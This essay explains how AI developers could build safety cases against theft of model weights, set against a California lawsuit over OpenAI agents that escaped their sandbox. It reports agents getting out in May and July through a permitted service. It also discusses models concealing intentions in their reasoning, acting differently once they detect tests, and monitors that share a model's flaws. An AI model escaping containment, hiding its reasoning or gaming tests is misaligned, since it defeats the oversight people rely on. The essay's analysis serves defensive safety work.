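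OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit seemed to single out his company for a problem that all the major AI developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the breach (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 cases are the company's own reports, not separately confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the claims.

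Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents. In another complaint from the same month, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups make claims against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. But similar incidents at other companies are not evidence that any company has solved the problem.

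The 80 cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many test runs produced them or how serious each one was. They would still refute any claim that the company's agents had almost never got out of control. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to California, the number is higher than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. If so, a state with the power to demand answers learned something that voluntary disclosure and invited investigators had not revealed.

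To decide the deception claim, the court can compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what it did, much as an auditor checks compliance. It doesn't have to decide how much containment is enough. For example, OpenAI has acknowledged that it hadn't switched on chain-of-thought monitoring for the evaluations that led to the breach, and the court could ask whether that fits a promise of constant oversight.

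The nuisance claim is more relevant to whether safeguards are sufficient. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, so the court may have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough for the danger. But the court would be judging tests that have already taken place, whereas a security threshold has to be met before the danger arises.

The fines would be small for OpenAI. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation. But the court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state is also seeking profits from the alleged misconduct and court orders that would change how OpenAI operates.

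The suit may also produce evidence. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. A court can order a company to hand over documents and let the other side read them under seal. People outside OpenAI might then examine its defences in detail without revealing the gaps to thieves.

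## What a convincing safety case would contain

A safety case sets out in writing the argument from evidence to a conclusion about whether containment is sufficient. The argument is necessary because even a complete set of a developer's test results, audit reports and incident logs does not establish sufficiency by itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

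### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has one top claim, supported by smaller claims that are split further until evidence can support each one directly. Each split also needs an argument that the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example whose top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". That claim rests on two others, that the system wouldn't help people carry out conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This split is complete if every cyberattack is either conventional or new. The evidence might include an experiment in which people with the system hacked no better than people without it. A sceptic could object that the experiment lasted only a day, for example, or that the split leaves something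 out.

The claim about conventional attacks is meant to hold "even absent safeguards". If it does, someone who stole the weights would gain little dangerous capability. The developer needs strong containment once it can no longer make this argument, which is roughly when the model crosses a capability threshold.

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit one to the regulator. Regulators had previously relied more on detailed rules, which an operator could follow without analysing how a fire might spread across the whole platform. An AI developer can likewise work through a list of security controls without analysing how a failure might spread through the whole system.

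### From oil platforms to AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for AI, sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. If AI systems become much more powerful, a developer might also defer to AI advisers that have proved credible.

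Most of these arguments don't help against theft, because a thief can retrain a trustworthy model and run it without the developer's control measures. Once a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, the developer has to argue that no one can steal it.

That argument has to be ready early, because the weights exist before the system is deployed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

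Later work asked how confident anyone could be in such a case. Barrett and colleagues took a small fragment of the hacking case, with seven parts that all had to hold, and calculated how confident they would need to be in each part to have 95% confidence in the whole. One method multiplies the confidence levels, and the other adds up the doubts. Both gave about 99.3% for each part:

0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

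7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%

They expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future. A full case also has many more than seven parts, and the calculation assumes that the case fails if any part fails. A developer could do better by supporting the same claim with two very different arguments, so that one might hold if the other is wrong.

Some older industries have standards for how much assurance work is enough. For aircraft software, DO-178C defines how rigorous that work must be for a given level of risk. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so each developer has to decide this for itself.

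### What OpenAI's guidelines require

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, while its training was on hold after that month's escape. In it, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks.) Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

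The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and should keep a model's written reasoning hidden from the software that grades it. They should repeatedly attack the sandbox using versions of the model saved during training, and attack every service the model could touch. They should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can edit, and an urgent alert should be able to pause a run automatically.

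These are sensible lessons from the summer. OpenAI's agents got out in May and July through a service they were supposed to use, so a red team that attacked only the sandbox's walls might have missed that route.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the guidelines, several senior people should each be able to veto a run, including a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. That rule wouldn't have helped on 27 June, because staff saw the alert.

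OpenAI also wants staff to record dissent, partly through "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that a run has gone badly and explain why. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists recording dissent among the highlights, along with audits, a complete account of residual risk, and public disclosure after an incident.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express points out. thezvi wants any attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, even if something stopped it or the model gave up. He also worries about what he calls the "enumeration pattern", presumably because a developer that lists the risks and deals with them one by one will miss those that aren't on the list. He thinks following all the guidelines would be far better than current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case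 for a sufficiently advanced AI.

For containment, the most important thing missing is a top-level claim that could turn out to be false. The highlights thezvi lists include no maximum chance of escape and don't mention criminals who steal weights. Without that maximum, the head of safety and the chief scientist could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to veto the run, because they tolerate different amounts of risk.

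OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases as a process, and describes the work of its four outside assessors as "complementing our safety cases". How convincing those cases are depends on their claims and the support for them.

### A worked case with invented numbers

The developer in this example is imaginary, and so are all its figures. Its top claim is:

*For the 12 months from 1 January, an organised criminal group has less than a 1% chance of obtaining usable weights of the model.*

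The developer must define these terms before arguing for the claim. An "organised criminal group" is the attacker in RAND's SL3, and the 1% covers all such groups together. "Usable weights" means enough of the model to run it at close to its full ability. An encrypted copy counts only if the thief also gets the key.

The developer then divides the 1% among attack paths. It groups RAND's attack vectors into five paths, allows each 0.15%, and keeps the remaining 0.25% for paths that nobody has listed.

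| Attack path | Allowance for the year | Useful evidence | Could tests alone support the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen staff login | 0.15% | Attacks on each layer of defence, and a map of what the layers share | No, they also need an argument that the layers fail separately |
| Bribed or threatened employee | 0.15% | The number of people with access, rules on joint approval, and records of similar crimes | No, testers may not bribe or threaten anyone |
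| Tampered software or hardware from a supplier | 0.15% | Inspections, and checks that separately built copies of a program match | No, but testers can plant tampered parts and see whether anyone notices |
| Flaw in the servers that run the model for customers | 0.15% | Thousands of automated attacks, and formal proofs of isolation | Perhaps, for known kinds of attack |
| Break-in at a data centre | 0.15% | Physical red-team exercises, and checks that stolen drives are unreadable | No, it would take about 2,000 exercises |
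| Anything else | 0.25% | How often past thieves used a path missing from earlier lists | No |
| **Total** | **1.00%** | | |

If the true chance for each path is below its allowance, then

P(theft) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ + p₆ < 5 × 0.15% + 0.25% = 1%

This holds whether or not the paths are independent. A gang that is good at stealing logins may also be good at finding flaws in servers, so there may be years in which both paths would have worked. The sum counts those years twice, so it can only overstate the total. If the paths were independent, the true total at these limits would be about 0.996%, so the simpler sum would be only slightly too high.

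The sum is complete only if every possible theft falls under some path. The developer could leave out a theft that combines bribery with tampered software, because whoever estimates each path may assume the other one covers it. It can avoid this by counting each theft under the step that first gave the thieves an advantage. If that step was the bribe, the figure for bribery has to include everything the thieves could do with the employee's help.

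Each allowance is only a limit, so the developer also has to estimate each path's actual risk separately and then check whether it fits. If all five estimates came out just below 0.15%, a reviewer should suspect that someone had chosen them to fit the allowance.

### Three layers and one password

A gang with a stolen staff login has to get past three layers. A network barrier separates ordinary staff computers from the storage cluster, two people must approve the release of the decryption key, and a limit on outgoing traffic should stop anyone from sending out a file as large as the model. The developer thinks each layer has a 10% chance of failing against everything criminals try during the year. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

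0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 = 0.1%

This fits within the allowance of 0.15%. But then a reviewer discovers that one administrator's credential can change the settings of all three layers. An administrator set it up years ago so that somebody could repair the system at night, and there is a 2% chance that criminals will get hold of it during the year. Whoever has it can open the barrier, approve the key twice and lift the traffic limit, so the chance of theft becomes

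0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%

That is 14 times the path's allowance and more than twice the limit for the entire case. Adding the other allowances brings the total to about 2.9%. The top claim would be unsupported even if the other four paths were completely secure.

The developer could protect the credential better, but would have to cut the 2% to about 0.05% to stay within the allowance. Removing the credential's control over one layer isn't enough either. A thief would still have to get past the remaining layer, but that layer fails 10% of the time, so the path's risk would be about 0.3%.

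The best option is to give each layer its own credential, held by different people, though even this might not be quite enough. If each new credential has a 2% chance of compromise that wasn't already included in the layer's 10% failure rate, each layer now fails 11.8% of the time, and all three fail together about 0.16% of the time. The developer would then need to improve one of the layers slightly.

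Layers can also fail together without sharing a credential. A gang that gets through the network barrier is probably more skilled than average, so it is also more likely to beat the other layers. If the network barrier fails 10% of the time, the key approval fails 30% of the time against gangs that have beaten the barrier, and the traffic limit fails half the time against gangs that have beaten both, the combined risk is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5%. The case would then fail even if each layer looked fine in its own test.

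### Figures that tests can and can't support

Testing each layer separately takes far fewer attempts than testing the whole path. If 29 attempts in a row fail against a layer, the developer can be 95% confident that the layer fails no more than about 10% of the time. Testing three layers this way would take 87 attempts, while supporting an overall failure rate of 0.15% by attacking the whole path would take almost 2,000. Even 87 is a lot, because each attempt would have to be as strong as everything criminals might try in a year. The reduction depends entirely on multiplying the three layers' failure rates, which is valid only if the layers are independent, and none of the 87 attempts tests that.

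The developer needs other evidence for independence. It can map the accounts, people, suppliers and software that each layer relies on, and look for any that layers share. It can also give testers an administrator's credential and see how many layers they can open with it. One such exercise would have found the problem in this example. But no number of exercises can show that the layers share nothing else, so the developer should state independence as an assumption and give its reasons for believing it.

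Bribery is harder. If 40 employees could each copy the weights alone, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of giving in to a bribe or threat, the chance that at least one does is about 4% per year, far above the allowance. The developer therefore has to require two people to act together to copy the weights. There are 780 possible pairs, so if employees gave in independently, the chance of a gang getting two would be about 0.08%, which is within the allowance. But a gang that has recruited one employee can ask her who else needs money. If her help gives the gang a 5% chance of recruiting a second, the chance of getting two rises to about 0.2%, which exceeds the allowance.

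Both the 0.1% and the 5% are guesses. Fraud cases at banks and casinos might give some idea of how often employees take bribes, but few of those employees had access to anything that a gang would value as much as a frontier model. The developer should try to make the result depend less on the guesses, for example by cutting the number of people with access from 40 to ten. That lowers the 0.2% to about 0.05%, and an auditor can check how many people have access.

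The 0.25% for unlisted paths is the least certain figure in the table, because testers can't attack a path that nobody has thought of. By allowing 0.25% out of a total of 1%, the developer assumes that at most a quarter of the risk comes from paths missing from its list. It could check this assumption by taking a list of attack paths written five years ago and finding what share of the major thefts since then used a path that wasn't on it. If half did, the allowance for unlisted paths should equal the 0.75% for all the listed paths combined, which would raise the total to 1.5%.

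Without such a reserve, a safety case usually counts unlisted risks as zero. A developer that adds up only the risks it has listed is assuming that its list is complete, even if it doesn't say so.

### Assumptions, doubts and an expiry date

The numbers are only part of the case. The developer also has to state what it has assumed, including:

- It knows where every copy of the weights is, including backups and the crash files that programs leave behind.
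- The layers share no credential, supplier or member of staff beyond those on its map.
- Criminals have no better hacking tools than the red teams had.
- Nobody has already stolen the weights or left a hidden way in.

Each assumption needs an owner, someone who will notice if it stops being true. The assumption about criminals' tools probably won't last a year.

The case should also list the evidence against its conclusion. For example, a red team may have reached the storage network, an alert may have gone unanswered for three days, or an audit may have found access requests that only one person had approved. The developer may have good answers to all of these, but readers can't judge the answers unless they know about the problems.

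The case would not be convincing if the developer were only 90% confident in each of its main claims. There are seven, one for each row of the table and one for the complete list of copies. If the claims are independent, multiplying gives 48% confidence that all seven are true. Without assuming independence, adding up the seven 10% chances of error guarantees only 30%.

Confidence also changes what the 1% means. Barrett and colleagues compare the problem to a weather forecast, where the forecast and the forecaster's record are separate things. Say the developer is 95% confident in its argument, but the chance of theft could be as high as 20% if the argument is wrong. Then its overall estimate should allow for up to

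0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

More than half of this total comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. More tests of a layer that already looks good would hardly change the total, so the developer would do better to look for mistakes in its own reasoning.

A case also needs an advance list of events that would void it. These might include somebody moving the weights to a new cluster, an administrator gaining control of two layers, a supplier reporting a break-in, or a red team succeeding.

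After such an event, the developer would have to check its defences before relying on the case again. American government agencies recommended something similar for AI agents in October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they want companies to have shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, and to confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. The agencies also recommend resuming training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, which is a weaker condition unless the leaders have said what would satisfy them.

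The case should expire even if nothing on the list happens. The claim covers 12 months, but the developer could set an earlier deadline for renewing the evidence, perhaps at six months. Renewal should mean repeating the tests and estimates.

Finally, the developer should pay someone to try to refute the case. Barrett and colleagues call doubts about a safety case "defeaters" and recommend that outsiders help look for them, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The reviewer could receive a fixed fee and a bonus for each serious doubt that the developer can't answer. Paying a bonus for every doubt would encourage the reviewer to submit trivial ones.

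Barrett and colleagues also suggest prioritizing doubts by how much each would lower confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. The shared credential would come first by this method, because it alone raises the total from 1% to 2.9% and an engineer might fix it in a week.

### Do safety cases make people look for the wrong evidence?

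In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, objects that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. This is confirmation bias, and it affects honest people too. In her view, safety analysis works because engineers look for ways a system could be unsafe, and asking them to argue that it is safe takes away that advantage.

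The British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol plane, supports her. The plane caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, not long after BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people involved in the safety case had assumed the plane was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork to confirm that. When BAE presented its work as finished, about 40% of the hazards it had identified were still "open" and about 30% "unclassified". An independent adviser and a Ministry of Defence team were supposed to check the work, but neither prevented this.

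An AI company could easily repeat this mistake. Its engineers know of no theft, so they might assume the weights are secure and look for evidence to put under each heading. They would also be in a hurry. David Robinson oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI model launches before leaving the company. He blames OpenAI's recent mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

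The best answer to Leveson's objection is to pay a reviewer to refute the case, because that reviewer has a reason to look for evidence the developer would rather not find. Listing the known counter-evidence also helps. But the Nimrod safety case failed despite having an outside adviser, so having a reviewer isn't enough. The reviewer must be able to publish doubts that the developer hasn't answered, and a doubt that would invalidate the case's top-level claim should stop the work until somebody resolves it.

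Haddon-Cave wanted Britain to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" to remind people what they were looking for. Keeping them seems right, because without a safety case, whoever decides whether a developer may continue will probably rely on an unwritten argument, which is just as prone to bias and much harder to check.

Leveson's objection counts strongly against a safety case that a developer writes, approves and keeps to itself. OpenAI's vetoes and pre-mortems should reduce the bias somewhat, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, but this wouldn't bring in anyone whose job is to prove the case wrong.

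### Are the numbers worth anything?

An entry like "0.15%" for bribery looks like a measurement but is mostly guesswork. Executives may remember the 1% total and forget how the developer got it. A developer that needs a total below 1% can also lower each guess slightly until the total is small enough.

Barrett and colleagues found that confidence in a safety case is hard to quantify, but that trying to quantify it can improve the case. They experimented with language models in place of human experts, using a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting estimates from a panel. Using models makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and a panel of language models with similar training may provide little more information than a single model.

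Ranges are better than single figures. If the developer thinks the risk from bribery is between 0.05% and 1%, and the other allowances hold, the total is between 0.9% and 1.85%, so it can't honestly claim that the total is below 1%. It could claim less than 2% and ask whether that is acceptable, or it could reduce the number of people with access and estimate the risk again.

A safety case without numbers would still rely on guesses. A developer could write that it has "three strong, complementary layers of defence", and this would sound just as convincing after someone found the shared credential. The calculation shows that the credential matters more than everything else in the case combined, and it would still do so if its chance of compromise were 1% or 4%. The numbers are most useful for comparisons like this and least useful when the total is close to the limit, so a developer whose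 total is 0.99% should probably treat the case as having failed.

### If the attacker is a state

If the attacker is a leading state, the structure of the case stays the same, but most of the evidence no longer supports it. If each layer failed 40% of the time against RAND's SL4 attacker, three independent layers would all fail together 6.4% of the time. The failure rates for five such paths would add up to 32%, not counting any paths missing from the list.

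Independence is also less believable when the attacker is a state. A criminal gang may have to choose between bribing an employee and tampering with a supplier's software, while a state can combine the two. It can also threaten an employee's relatives, or keep a flaw secret until it needs it. The reserve for unlisted paths would have to be much larger, since states keep their best methods secret, and nobody outside a few intelligence agencies could say how much larger.

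Commercial testers can't easily imitate a state attacker, so the developer would need a government's help to attack its systems in tests and review its safety case. The developer would also need to redesign those systems to have fewer copies of the weights and far fewer ways to reach them, because adding layers to the old design wouldn't help much if a state could get around all of them in the same way.

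If the developer still can't support a claim of 1%, or even 10%, it should make a weaker claim that it can support, for instance that a state would need at least a year and that the developer would probably notice. Whether that is enough to justify training the model depends on risk tolerance, and better arguments about security can't settle it.

### If the attacker is the model itself

Unlike a criminal, a model starts inside the sandbox, so it has already completed the first steps of an attack, and thousands of copies can try to get out at once. A 10% chance of failure over a year of criminal attacks is therefore a poor guide to what those copies could do in an afternoon. The top claim would also have to change, perhaps to a less than 1% chance that, during one training run, any agent reaches a computer outside the sandbox or copies the weights without permission.

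A developer can argue that its model isn't capable of escaping or is trustworthy enough not to try, but it can't make similar claims about every potential thief. OpenAI relies on a mixture of arguments about capability and trustworthiness. It writes that its layers "reduce dependence on any single safeguard", but a safety case would have to show by how much.

A hidden connection between layers could also make several fail at once. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, anything that leads the model to misbehave might also lead the monitor to overlook the misbehavior. If training teaches a model to hide its intentions in its written reasoning, the developer loses both its reason to trust the model and its best way of catching misbehavior. Keeping that reasoning away from the graders, as OpenAI recommends, should make this less likely, because the model then isn't rewarded for reasoning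 that looks harmless.

Tests are also weaker evidence when the model might recognise them and behave better as a result. Robinson warns that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently once deployed. The developer would therefore need separate evidence that its models try as hard in tests as they would in a real escape. OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track whether models notice that they are being tested.

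Testing can also be dangerous. The American agencies advise companies to use AI systems as red teams only where an agent that exceeds its instructions couldn't harm critical systems. They also want companies to give particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model without monitoring, since an escape could become a theft through these channels.

The expiry date changes most, because a model in training might become ten times more capable between January and March, which is unlikely for a criminal gang. If a developer tests its sandbox only against the version saved on the first day, a version from a month later may have learned to use a flaw that the earlier one couldn't find. The safety case should therefore become void whenever a new version does better on hacking tests than every version the developer has used to attack the sandbox. The training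 run would then stop until the developer had attacked the sandbox with the new version and updated its estimates.
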